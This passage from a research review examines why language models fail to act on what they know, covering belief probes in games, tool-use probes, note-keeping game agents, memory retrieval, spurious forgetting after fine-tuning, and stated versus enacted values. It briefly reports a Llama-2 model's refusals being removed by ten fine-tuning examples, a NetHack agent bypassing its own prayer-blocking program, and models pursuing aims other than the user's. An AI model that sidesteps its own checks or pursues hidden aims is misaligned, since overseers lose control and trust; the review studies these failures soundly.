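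Not all of this loss comes from ignoring beliefs. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, and in about half of such games one action has the higher payoff whatever the opponent does. In the example they print, B yields 9.6 or 7.9, depending on the opponent's action, and A yields 4.2 or 4.4. A model that chooses A there has failed to compare the payoffs, whatever it believes about the opponent. Analysing only the games in which the best action depends on the opponent would isolate the use of beliefs.

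Llama also had a bias towards the letter A. When A was the better action, it often gave A a probability above 90%, but when B was better, it gave B a much lower probability. Llama still favored A when the researchers listed B first. Stating the belief in the prompt partly corrected the bias, so some of the gap was a failure of strategy use that had little to do with the opponent.

The gap is smaller in GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model. Its activations are not public, so the researchers used its stated beliefs instead. Acting on those beliefs would have raised the model's expected payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three.

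### Whether the probe found the right belief

One objection is that the probe may have found only part of what governs the model's choice. If the belief is spread across many directions, steering along one of them would have little effect.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that this would explain the gap but not remove it. Each later part of the model begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, as a linear probe does. Accurate information was therefore easily available when the model chose, and if the choice did not draw on it, the model failed to use information it had. They add that the payoff comparison does not depend on how the model represents its beliefs, and that the gap also appears with stated beliefs, which are measured without a probe.

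The reply refutes the claim that the information was missing, but it does not show that the model held the decoded belief and acted against it. A later layer can use a direction in the activations only if training has given it the right weights. A model without those weights lacks part of the policy rather than failing to carry it out.

Another of their results suggests that the model does not always use the probed belief to choose its action. In one version, the opponent was one of two types, and the prompt described the types only by their payoffs. The probe identified the type least accurately in this version, yet Llama chose the best action in 94% of games, more often than when the prompt also stated how each type played. The model could apparently play well from the payoffs and past moves without working out the type.

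### Needing a tool and calling one

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) suggest a possible mechanism for such failures in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They tested four small models on arithmetic problems with a calculator and on factual questions with a search tool. A tool counted as necessary if the model answered wrongly at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, the models called a tool unnecessarily, or failed to call a necessary one, in 27–54% of cases.

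Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to read whether the model needed the tool and another to read whether it would call it. In the last layers, at the final token of the question, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles, so moving the activations towards "needed" hardly moved them towards "call". In the two models they traced case by case, most mismatches between need and action occurred where the first probe was right about the need but the model did not act accordingly.

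Perpendicular directions alone are weak evidence, because any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are likely to be nearly perpendicular unless something aligns them. The first probe may also detect how hard a problem looks rather than the model's judgment that it needs help, especially in arithmetic, where harder problems tend to be longer. Steering along the "call" direction corrected 66–100% of the mistaken choices, so that direction affects behaviour. Cheng and colleagues did not steer along the "needed" direction, and they describe the evidence for it as correlational.

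The results also show why asking a model can mislead. When models were first asked whether a tool was necessary, their answers were much less accurate than the probe. On 49% of the problems, asking also changed whether Qwen3-8B then used the calculator.

A developer can still use the probe's reading. When Cheng and colleagues used it to control whether Qwen3-8B called a tool, the model's mismatches in arithmetic fell from 42% to 9%. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead turned the reading into a sentence at the start of the model's answer, such as "I need to use a tool for this question". This cut tool calls by 38% with a 1.7% loss of accuracy. Neither improvement proves that the model had already judged whether it needed the tool, because each probe was trained on hundreds of labelled examples that the model did not have.

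## Agents that keep notes: lessons missing, unused or used without success

In most of the experiments so far, researchers supplied the strategy or tested one the model already had. Many agents are now meant to develop their own strategies by writing down what they learn on one task and reading those notes before the next. Improving over a series of tasks is called continual learning. Some systems do it by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An agent that keeps notes leaves its weights fixed, so what it learns carries over to later runs only through its saved files.

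An agent that keeps notes may fail to improve because it draws no lesson from its experience, or a wrong one. It may also leave the lesson out of its notes, fail to find it later, or find it and apply it badly.

### Twenty rounds of games

In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at chess and some of them at Go and Hex on small boards. They also tested six models at NetHack, a long dungeon game. In the harder of two chess conditions, each round had 40 games against Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength. The agent learned only from the 16 training games. Another 12 tested it against opponents of similar strength, and the last 12 against a stronger one.

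After the training games, the agent received the full records and a rating of each of its moves from Stockfish at the highest skill setting. It could then write or revise programs, strategies and notes for the next round. It never saw the records or scores of the 24 held-out games, which tested whether its lessons carried over to new games. The cycle ran 20 times.

The most useful lessons were often programs. Claude Fable 5 wrote its own chess engine, a program that looks ahead to choose moves, and improved it after particular mistakes. For example, after failing to win from winning positions, it changed how the engine treated repeated positions, which can end a game in a draw. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote an engine and put an instruction at the top of its notes to run it at once, without inspecting anything first.

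Singh and colleagues call the efficiency of this learning plasticity. In its simplest form, it is the gain in held-out score divided by the cost of the training games and revisions:

$$P = \frac{S_T - S_0}{C_T}$$

The main comparison covers the gain up to the point where a fitted curve had completed 90% of its rise. Averaged over the three board games, Sol gained 298 percentage points per $1,000 and Fable gained 57, although Fable reached the higher score. The ranking depends on the game. In NetHack, Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420, while Claude Opus 5.5's rose from about 2,000 to 6,000.

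### Absent, unused or used

To find out where learning failed, Singh and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, examine the board games. It first listed the agent's mistakes without seeing the saved items. It then judged whether any saved item covered each mistake and whether the agent had used that item. An item counted as used only if the logs showed the agent reading or running it.

| Saved item covering the mistake | Possible causes |
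|---|---|
| Absent | The agent drew no lesson from earlier games, or did not save it |
| Unused | The agent did not find the item, or ignored it |
| Used, but the mistake still occurred | The lesson was poor or did not fit the position, or the agent applied it badly |

They also counted how often agents used any relevant item, whether or not the agent made a mistake. In chess, GPT-5.6 Luna used one in only about 2% of the decisions where one was relevant, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 13%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 49% and GPT-5.5 in 72%. These models generally improved little. If a reminder would have made them use their notes and play better, they had a production deficiency.

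GPT-5.5 comes closest to showing a failure to carry out a known policy. In the harder chess condition, it used its saved items in at least 96% of relevant decisions from round 2 to round 8, but in no more than half from round 9 on, although the items had not changed. It clearly still had them available, but nobody tested whether a reminder would have made it use them again or improved its play.

The other four models all used relevant items in 94–98% of decisions, so frequency of use cannot explain why their results differed so much. In the harder condition, Fable's held-out score rose from 37.5% to an average of 73.3% over the last five rounds, and Claude Opus 5's from 25.0% to 66.4%. Sol started near zero and reached 36.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 improved only modestly, mainly in the easier condition, where it rose from zero to 19%.

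### A poor lesson or poor application

Among the frequent users, 83–99% of the remaining failures occurred while a relevant item was in use. This mostly reflects how often these agents used saved items, so it is only weak evidence that the items were unhelpful. An agent that uses a saved item in 96% of its decisions would make about 96% of its mistakes with one in use even if the items had no effect. The two measures do not match exactly, because a failure is counted as occurring with a relevant item in use only if the item covers that particular mistake.

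The rate of mistakes is more informative. The frequent users made about 0.16 identified mistakes per relevant decision, against 0.38 for the other models, but they may have been better players. Within a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, the share of failures that occurred with a covering item in use rose from 6.5% in the first five rounds to 52% in the last five, while mistakes per relevant decision hardly changed, from 0.42 to 0.41. This would be a utilization deficiency if the notes were good, but they may have been too poor to help.

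Individual games show that both kinds of failure occur. Luna had been losing games by running out of its 64 model calls, so it saved an instruction to play the first legal move listed. It then followed this bad lesson faithfully. In the last round, 65% of its held-out moves were the first on the list, and in one game it gave away a knight on move three.

In NetHack, Claude Opus 5.5 had saved a program that blocked its character from praying when prayer was dangerous. The model sent the prayer keystrokes directly, and the character died. It then added a rule to pray only through the program, but in later runs it still sometimes bypassed the program.

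A third case fits neither description. GPT-5.5 saved many notes and checks against capturing a certain pawn too early, but its program consulted a saved list of prepared opening moves before running the checks. In the last round, the program still chose the forbidden capture from that list without reaching the checks, although the lesson was sound and the agent ran the program as intended.

When an agent lets its own engine choose every move, as Sol did in a held-out game it won, mistakes probably come from the engine, which is the saved lesson, rather than from how the agent applies it. But agents can also set the engine's search time or overrule it. Singh and colleagues leave separating bad lessons from bad application to future work, and suggest removing or replacing saved items, or forcing agents to use them.

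Sol's engine contained a list of moves to avoid in particular positions. In the one example of removal, the researchers deleted an entry from this list, and later versions of the engine played the bad move again, so the entry had been preventing it. The entry could help only if exactly the same position came up.

### Swapping the notes

The most direct way to separate a poor lesson from poor application is to exchange notes between agents. Fable and Sol are a good pair, because both used their notes almost all the time but scored very differently. Singh and colleagues' results already fill four of the six cells for the harder chess condition:

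| Player | No notes | Sol's notes | Fable's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | 37% | to be measured |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38% | to be measured | 73% |

If only the quality of the notes mattered, Sol would score 73% with Fable's notes and Fable would drop to 37% with Sol's. If the two sets of notes were equally good and the gap came from the agents themselves, neither score would change. If Sol scored 55% with Fable's notes, the notes would account for about half of the gap. If both agents did worse with the other's notes than with their own, each set would work better for the agent that wrote it, perhaps because of how the notes are written.

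For a fair comparison, the evaluator should freeze both sets of notes and use the same new games for every pairing of agent and notes. Twelve games are too few, since one win moves the score by eight percentage points. With 200 games, the margin of error would be about seven points either way. The logs must also record whether each agent used the borrowed notes, because an agent that ignores the notes doesn't test them. A second version of the experiment could force the agent to run the borrowed engine on every move. Exchanging the programs and the written advice separately would show which of them matters.

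Researchers have also swapped notes between models on other tasks. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Mistral Large solved 6.4% of tasks without notes, 17.0% with its own notes and 28.9% with Claude Sonnet 5's. It could evidently apply better lessons than it had written, although it may also have benefited from having a complete set of notes from the first trial. Sonnet 5 also improved with Mistral's notes, from 24.8% to 31.4%.

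Studies differ on whose notes work best. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents gained from other models' notes, but most from their own. In *GRASP* (2026), strong models did worse with guides written by weaker ones than with their own. But *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that guides based on weaker models' work carried over better than those based on stronger models', and that guides based on several models' work did best.

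How much saved notes help depends on the model that reads them as well as the one that writes them. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes giving the same saved guidance to several models. On tasks where the guidance contained procedures, the smallest model gained nothing and the two largest open-weight models gained 13.5 and 16.6 points. On customer-service tasks, where the guidance was mainly about what to check, the smallest model gained 13.4 points and three larger ones showed no measurable gain. A model that already makes the right checks gains little from being told to make them, so a small gain does not always mean that the model applied the guidance poorly.

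### Sound principles that never became moves

Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, looked for lessons that agents had written down but did not carry out. They had four kinds of note-keeping agent play 128 games each of Four in a Row, Othello on a 6-by-6 board, and CircleCat, in which the player places walls one at a time to stop a cat from reaching the edge of the board. They scored each move as well as the result. In CircleCat, for example, they measured how much a wall lengthened the cat's shortest way out.

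Most of the human players improved on these measures within about a dozen games. In CircleCat, all nine participants got better at lengthening the cat's escape route. The agents' gains were irregular and often disappeared.

One agent had saved the principle that walls should close gateways shared by several escape routes. But in its fiftieth game, it waited until the cat was one step from the top edge and then blocked one exit, and the cat escaped through another. The agent then made its strategy text about 11% longer. In the next game, it again waited until the cat was next to the edge, and the cat escaped through the same cell.

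Guo and colleagues say that the agent never turned the strategy into a procedure for choosing moves. But to get a move from a rule about shared gateways, a player still has to find the escape routes and see in time where they meet, just as the weaker coding agents given only advice still had to write the code. The agent may not have known how to do this, in which case a reminder would not help. Giving it a small program that marks the shared gateways on the board would test this. If the agent then placed its walls in time, finding the gateways was the missing step.

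Some failures came even earlier in the process. In Four in a Row, an agent wrongly announced a winning move because it had misjudged which pieces formed a line. Better strategic notes would not have helped it. These cases come from a qualitative reading of selected games, so they do not show how common each kind of failure is.

### Gain over a run without memory

A high score after many tasks does not prove that an agent has learned anything, since it may have been good from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore compare each agent with itself. They run it once through a series of related problems with its memory, and once on the same problems without any memory of the others. The gain is the difference in average reward, as a share of the room for improvement:

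$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{memory}} - \bar{r}_{\text{none}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{none}}}$$

Each of the six tasks has a hidden pattern for the agent to discover. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and earns more for using fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, some names and formats change, so part of what it has learned becomes wrong. In another, it forecasts furniture sales over 12 rounds, with a maximum score of 12. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.18 without memory and 10.02 with it, so its gain was 4.84 of a possible 6.82 points, or 71%.

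Averaged over all six tasks, gains were much smaller:

| Form of memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history of earlier problems | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Notes that the model keeps up to date | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves relevant ones | not tested | 20.2% |
| ACE, a playbook revised after each problem | not tested | 8.6% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did work better than the notes and the playbook, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 produced the same gain as the full history. An agent that keeps everything does not have to decide in advance what will matter. The difference between the first two rows, 7 points for Sonnet and 12 for GPT-5.4, therefore roughly measures what is lost when a model condenses its experience. However, the history eventually becomes too long to keep,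 and these series had at most 120 problems.

Notes can also make an agent perform worse. In a poker task, Sonnet earned a total reward of about 317 without memory, 340 with the full history and 115 with its own notes. In the sales task, however, the same kind of notes gave the best result of any system.

The gain shows whether memory helped, but not which step failed. In one sales run, the agent drew bad lessons because it gave too much weight to the latest result and too little to the long-term trend. After one round, it decided it had predicted too many sales of a bed frame in New York, and forecast about 230 a year for the next five years. A round later, it decided it had predicted too few, and forecast growth from 321 to 580.

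### Information that was never found

Agents that answer questions from stored conversations or documents fail more often because they don't find the relevant passage than because they find it and don't use it correctly. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested GPT-5-mini on 1,540 questions from LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations. They combined three ways of storing the conversations with three ways of searching them. Depending on the combination, the model lacked the necessary information on 11–46% of all questions, and had something relevant but still answered wrongly on 4–8%. Missing information accounted for 61–91% of the errors.

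Better search raised average accuracy from 57% to 77%, while changing the storage method shifted it by only 3 to 8 points. Storing the conversations unedited worked at least as well as extracting facts or writing summaries in all but one comparison. However, Yuan and colleagues' retrieval failures include cases where the detail was never stored, so some of these failures arose when the system wrote its notes.

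In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that search a large collection of documents. Human annotators had marked which documents contained enough to answer each of 830 difficult questions. For five of the six agents, most errors (51.6–64.1%) occurred in runs that never found any of these documents. The sixth, Kimi K2.6, had found at least one in 52% of its errors.

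These figures probably understate the effect of missing evidence, because finding one marked document was enough for a question's evidence to count as found. In 43% of the errors that gpt-oss-120b made after finding at least one marked document, it had only part of the marked evidence. However, some errors came from runs that never gave an answer. Leaving those runs out lowers the share of errors made without any marked evidence from 57% to 39% for Tongyi DeepResearch, one of the five agents, and from 48% to 24% for Kimi.

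Comparing agents on the same question shows the importance of finding evidence more clearly. On 366 questions, some agents found a marked document and others did not. The agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not. All six agents used the same search engine, so the differences in what they found came from their queries.

The contrast with chess probably comes from the tasks. To answer a question about a conversation, an agent mostly just has to find the stored fact. A chess agent knows where its notes are, but still has to use them to work out a good move.

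Personal assistants have to remember a user's preferences and notice when they matter. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested 16 memory systems on 1,000 preferences of invented users. For each preference, they asked the assistant about it directly and separately made a request that the preference should affect, such as planning a spring picnic for someone with hay fever. Even the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall.

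They then examined 722 cases in which GPT-4o-mini, using Mem0, recalled a preference but did not act on it. They first added the original conversation to the request. If the assistant then took the preference into account, they attributed the failure to retrieval. If not, they added the preference to the request in a plain sentence. They attributed the failure to comprehension if that worked and to application if it did not.

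| Cause, as a share of failures | Preference stated outright | Mentioned in passing | Had to be inferred | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 48.7% | 11.3% | 24.9% | 30.7% |
| Comprehension | 34.8% | 69.6% | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| Application | 16.5% | 19.0% | 14.2% | 16.2% |

The label "comprehension" is doubtful in the first column, because a model should need little help to understand a user who says that pollen gives them hay fever every spring. The plain sentence also works as a reminder, so many of these failures may be production deficiencies, in which the model understood the preference but did not use it without a reminder. An evaluator could check by leaving the conversation in the prompt and asking the model to consider whether anything in it affects the request. This would remind the model without stating the preference.

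## Forgetting after further training: lost knowledge or lost access

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. This changes the model's weights and often weakens abilities the model already had. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

After further training, a model may score lower on an old task because it no longer produces a fact when asked, even though the fact is still in its weights. Similarly, models in an earlier experiment could name some words only after being given the first letter. A few examples may restore access to such a fact, but if the fact is gone, the model has to be taught it again.

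*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) opens with the case of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused every harmful request in a standard test. After training on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, it refused none. Training on ten refusals then brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. Zheng and colleagues found it implausible that ten examples could wipe out extensive safety training. But refusing is a simple behaviour that ten examples might also teach to a model that never had safety training. Facts about individual people make a better test, because a model can't learn one person's birthday from another's.

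### Invented biographies

Zheng and colleagues therefore trained a new model from scratch on short biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 50,000 of these people (the old task), which taught it to answer questions but gave it no new facts. Next, they trained it on questions and answers about 20,000 people who were not in the biographies (the new task).

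Accuracy on the old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps on the new one. To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers copied the model at many points in training, retrained each copy once on the questions about half of the people from the old task, and tested it on the other half. After this retraining, copies from throughout the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of the new task still scored 96%.

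The two sets of scores use different measures. The fall to 10% is in the probability the model gave to the first token of the right answer, while the 96% is the share of answers that were completely right. This does not weaken the result, because getting the whole answer right is harder. By that stricter measure, the model scored 11% at the end without the retraining.

### The logic of the recovery test

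The test works only if the retraining material contains no information about the tested facts. In that case, a model that never held those facts will do no better than chance after retraining, so a model that does much better than chance must have held them before retraining.

Zheng and colleagues define spurious forgetting in these terms. Let $M_A$ be the model after the old task, $M_B$ the same model after the new task, and $M_{A'}$ the model after retraining. If $L$ is the average error on the old task, forgetting is spurious when

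$$L(M_B) \gg L(M_A) \quad \text{and} \quad L(M_{A'}) = L(M_A)$$

Exact equality is too strict for practical use, since a partial recovery also shows that the model kept something. Suppose a model knew facts about 1,000 people and now answers 10% of the questions correctly. An evaluator retrains it on 500 of the people, chosen at random, and tests it on the other 500. Two other models receive the same retraining as controls:

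| Model | Correct answers about the 500 tested people |
|---|---|
| The model that seems to have forgotten | 400 (80%) |
| A copy saved before the forgetting | 490 (98%) |
| A model that never learned about the tested people | 10 (2%) |

The saved copy's score of 98 is the best to expect after this retraining, and the score of 2 from the model that never learned the facts shows how much guessing and leaks can contribute. The model that forgot the facts scored 80 after retraining, so it had kept about (80 − 2)/(98 − 2) = 81% of what could have come back. The other 19% may be gone, or a different kind of retraining might recover it, so a failed recovery is weaker evidence that knowledge was lost than a successful recovery is that it was kept.

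In the invented biographies, everyone at a given company works in the same city. Retraining can leak answers indirectly by teaching the model which city goes with which company, so a model that had lost a person's city but kept the employer could work out the city from the employer.

The result of a recovery test also depends on which facts it includes. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that facts a model recalled only some of the time before fine-tuning were the most easily lost. A test limited to facts the model knew well would therefore make forgetting look more reversible than it is.

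When there is no suitable retraining material, an evaluator can retrain the model on the tested facts themselves and measure whether it relearns them faster than it learns new ones. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, did this with 576 invented facts and Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each fact, one copy of the model learned it, another saw the same name and answer but never together, and a third learned a wrong answer. After all the copies had trained on about 3,000 other facts, the copy that had learned the fact relearned it fastest. The copy that had learned a wrong answer had no advantage over the one that had never learned an answer, so practice at answering the question does not seem to explain the result. The saving was small, about 0.7 of the roughly four updates that a new fact needed, or 18%. The forgetting was only partial, but the advantage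 remained after Zhou adjusted for what the model could still answer.

### What "task alignment" means

Zheng and colleagues summarize their explanation as "Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge". Alignment here means the ability to apply knowledge to a particular kind of task, not agreement with human values. A product would fit their results better than a sum, because a model with all the knowledge but no task alignment scores close to zero.

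Their evidence comes from the directions in which training moved the weights. The first 150 steps of the new task changed the weights in nearly the same space as the old task had, which the researchers interpret as undoing the old alignment. Later steps moved the weights in very different directions, especially in the lower layers, which are closest to the input. Zheng and colleagues therefore tried keeping the lower layers fixed during the new task:

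| Training on the new task | Old task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11% | 99.9% |
| Best earlier method without old data that kept the new task above 99% | 23% | 99.4% |
| Lower layers frozen | 44% | 99.9% |
| 20% of the old data mixed in | 77% | 99.9% |
| 50% of the old data mixed in | 81% | 99.9% |

Freezing beat every other method that doesn't need old data, but it preserved access to less than half of what the recovery test had shown was still there. In the safety example, freezing six layers cut the success rate of harmful requests from 99.8% to 1.2%. Freezing has a drawback when the new task contains new facts. In two such tests, freezing three or more layers from the start lowered the scores.

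The old and new tasks use the same kinds of question, so it is unclear what alignment the model lost. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a more concrete mechanism. They also used invented biographies, but drew the new people's answers from only half of the possible answers. The model's recall of old people whose answers were in the other half collapsed, then partly recovered while the model trained only on the new people, and afterwards slowly declined.

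For each old fact $a$, the researchers split the change in the scores that the model gave to possible answers into two parts:

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

Here $c(t)$ is the average change for all old facts of the same kind, and $v_a(t)$ is the change specific to one fact. Subtracting $c(t)$ removed the collapse completely and left only the slow decline. The model had shifted toward the new answers for everybody, but it had mostly kept the information about which old answer belonged to whom.

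When Palit and colleagues drew the new answers from both halves, they saw no sudden collapse. Zheng and colleagues did see one, even though they drew old and new answers from the same lists, so a shift towards new answers does not fully explain their result.

### Restoring an ability without retraining

Sun, Yang and colleagues had already suggested in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) that a better prompt might be enough to recover forgotten abilities. They trained several models on a series of language tasks and examined the tasks on which performance had fallen most. When asked whether one sentence followed from another, one model answered "Health and Wellness", a label from a later task about topics.

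The researchers gave the models the beginning of a correct rationale. Llama 2 13B returned to its old level when given 30% of it on one task and 40% on another, while the smallest model required 80%. But Sun and colleagues found that giving more than the first 20% could reveal information about the answer, so full recovery at these levels does not prove that the ability had survived.

They then used an automatic search to find meaningless text that, when added to the question, would make the model answer correctly. This worked for more than 90% of the sampled failures. If the abilities had survived, these failures were production deficiencies. However, the search ran separately for each question and aimed directly at producing the right answer or the start of a correct rationale. Because there were only two or three possible answers, the search might also succeed on a model that had never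 learned the task. Running it on such a model would show how much of the 90% reflects surviving ability.

### Tests on pretrained models in 2026

Palit and colleagues repeated their experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. They trained it on new facts and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. When the new facts were arbitrary, such as employers assigned at random to invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered without retraining on them. Recall never recovered by itself when the new facts were about real products and their makers. The researchers suggest that a product's type hints at its maker, so the shift towards new answers stays useful and training never reverses it.

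In both cases, removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random direction did nothing. So a steady decline can also be mostly a loss of access.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating one statement, the model ended up answering 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. When they used varied examples instead, it answered 46% correctly. Teaching the later facts with varied examples raised retention of the original fact by 38 percentage points, while teaching the original fact that way made no clear difference.

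Even when the model failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given the original statement. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that a raised probability does not show that the fact can be recovered.

A model can also remain able to recover a behaviour after it stops producing it, but not indefinitely. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English and French, then on English alone. It stopped producing French well before step 100, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after step 100. The model recovered French immediately if French text returned to its training before that step, but relearned it much less well if the text returned later.

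In an artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues found that a behaviour disappears after a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the size of each training step. The representations decay after a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would make the behaviour last ten times as many steps and the representations a hundred times as many.

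The models in the experiments described here have at most 4 billion parameters, so the step counts and percentages may not apply to frontier models.

### Examples the model never learned

A fine-tuned model may also fail because it never learned the material. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, tested models on their own training examples after training had levelled off. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question and called it unlearned if the model chose the right answer in less than 20% of its attempts, which with five attempts means never. On average, 15.3% of the examples were unlearned. A model guessing independently each time among four options would get all five wrong only 24% of the time, so the test probably misses many examples that the model was guessing at.

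Xue and colleagues trace these failures to five causes. Only one is missing knowledge, where the original model lacks facts that the training example takes for granted. In the others, the example contradicts something the model firmly believes, the training examples contradict one another, later examples displace what the model learned from earlier ones, or the model trains too little on rare or complicated cases.

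To address missing facts, they collected background documents and continued the model's general training on them before repeating the fine-tuning. Accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests rose by 9 to 14 points, while fine-tuning for longer helped little. These gains cover whole tests, so they do not show how many of the unlearned examples the models then learned.

### Choosing the remedy

| Finding | Likely diagnosis | Remedy |
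|---|---|---|
| Known before, and returns after retraining on other material | Lost access | Brief realignment on a few old examples |
| Known before, but does not return although the saved copy passes | Probably lost knowledge | Teach the content again |
| Never known, and the original model lacks the background facts | Missing knowledge | Teach the background facts, then repeat the fine-tuning |
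| Never learned, although the original model has the background facts | Conflicting examples or too little practice | Correct the examples or train longer |

*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes diagnosing true forgetting when the model's internal representations have moved beyond a set distance. This shortcut could mislead, because in experiments by Palit and colleagues the representations of all the old facts moved a long way together, yet the facts survived.

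Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, helps prevent both kinds of loss. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), facts a model already knew were 90% less likely to deteriorate if the fine-tuning included them. Replay can also protect facts that it leaves out. If replaying 20% of the old data in the biography experiment had preserved only the replayed examples, the model would have scored about 20% + 0.8 × 11% = 29% on the old task, but it scored 77%. Developers who lack the old data can have the original model generate substitutes. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes using both kinds of replay to fine-tune Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from Nvidia.

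## Rules and values that a model states and does not follow

A model that has a good policy and can carry it out may still not follow it, because it acts on another aim, meaning a result that its choices consistently favour, whether or not it ever states it. Lessons, reminders and retraining are all based on the assumption that the model will follow such a policy. Suppose the legal assistant can read its table and can tell that the user wants the law quickly, but its training rewarded successful searches. It may then search every time, and search well. A lesson about the table would add nothing, and a reminder would help only if it outweighed the effect of that training. Gemma 2 may have had a similar conflict in the slot-machine game, where it was instructed both to follow a rule and to maximize its winnings.

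A model's statements about its rules and values are weak evidence of its aims, just as a correct definition is weak evidence that the model can apply a concept. It is fairly easy to find a mismatch between what a model says and what it does, but harder to show that another aim caused the mismatch.

### A criterion for misalignment

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) proposes a criterion for misalignment in an appendix about Codex, an OpenAI model that completes computer programs. If a user would prefer output A but the model produces B, the failure counts as misalignment when the model can produce A and can tell situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

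Here, a model is "capable" of a task if a better prompt, a little fine-tuning or a direct edit to its internals can bring out an ability it already has. It is also capable if it succeeds at another task that requires the same ability.

Chen and colleagues applied the criterion to bugs. They gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. In one condition the example solutions were correct, and in another they contained subtle mistakes, such as counting one step too few. Codex wrote worse code after the faulty examples, and the gap was larger in larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

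The evidence for the first half of the criterion is that Codex wrote better code after correct examples. Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely that faulty examples might confuse the model and leave it unable to write good code, because the public code it learned from is full of such bugs. They had less evidence for the second half, that Codex could tell when a user wanted correct code. They based this conclusion on the assumption that a little fine-tuning would teach it to recognize an instruction to write correct code.

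The gap grew with model size, which is the best sign that the models had an aim other than writing correct code. If a lack of ability caused the extra bugs, larger models should have been less affected. But if the models aimed to continue the text in the same manner, larger ones should have been better at matching its flaws. Sinha and colleagues later suggested the same explanation for why models made more errors after seeing errors in their own earlier answers.

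The criterion also covers failures that don't involve another aim. GPT-5 ignored the table on the Korean law server until prompted to look there. It could therefore use the table, and it could presumably infer that the user wanted the law by the shortest route. By the criterion, ignoring the table was misalignment, although the model may not have considered the table at all. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their definition has various problems. To show that a model had another aim, an evaluator has to answer a further question, which is in the last row here.

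| Question | Useful evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model have done what the user wanted? | Success with a better prompt, after a little fine-tuning, or on a task that includes the same step | The prompt or the training may have supplied the ability |
| Could it tell what the user wanted? | Correct answers about the request, or actions that change when the request changes | The model may work this out when asked but not while acting |
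| Was it acting on another aim? | Failures that change when researchers vary the suspected aim, and that persist when the request is clear | A habit can produce the same pattern |

### Stated values and the advice that follows

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) compared the values that models endorse with the advice they write. They collected 4,941 requests for advice on everyday and political dilemmas, rewritten so that none named a value. For each request, the model rated ten values from a standard psychological list, including security, benevolence, achievement and power. It rated a value +1 if good advice should encourage it, −1 if good advice should discourage it, and 0 if neither.

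The model replied to the user in separate queries, once directly and once after four steps of written reasoning. A second model then listed the values that had shaped the advice, and a third marked whether the advice encouraged or discouraged each value. Their combined labels agreed fairly well with human labels, though less well than two people agreed with each other.

The main measure, the alignment rate, is the average of three F1 scores, one for each rating $c$:

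$$\text{alignment rate} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c \in \{-1,0,+1\}} \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}$$

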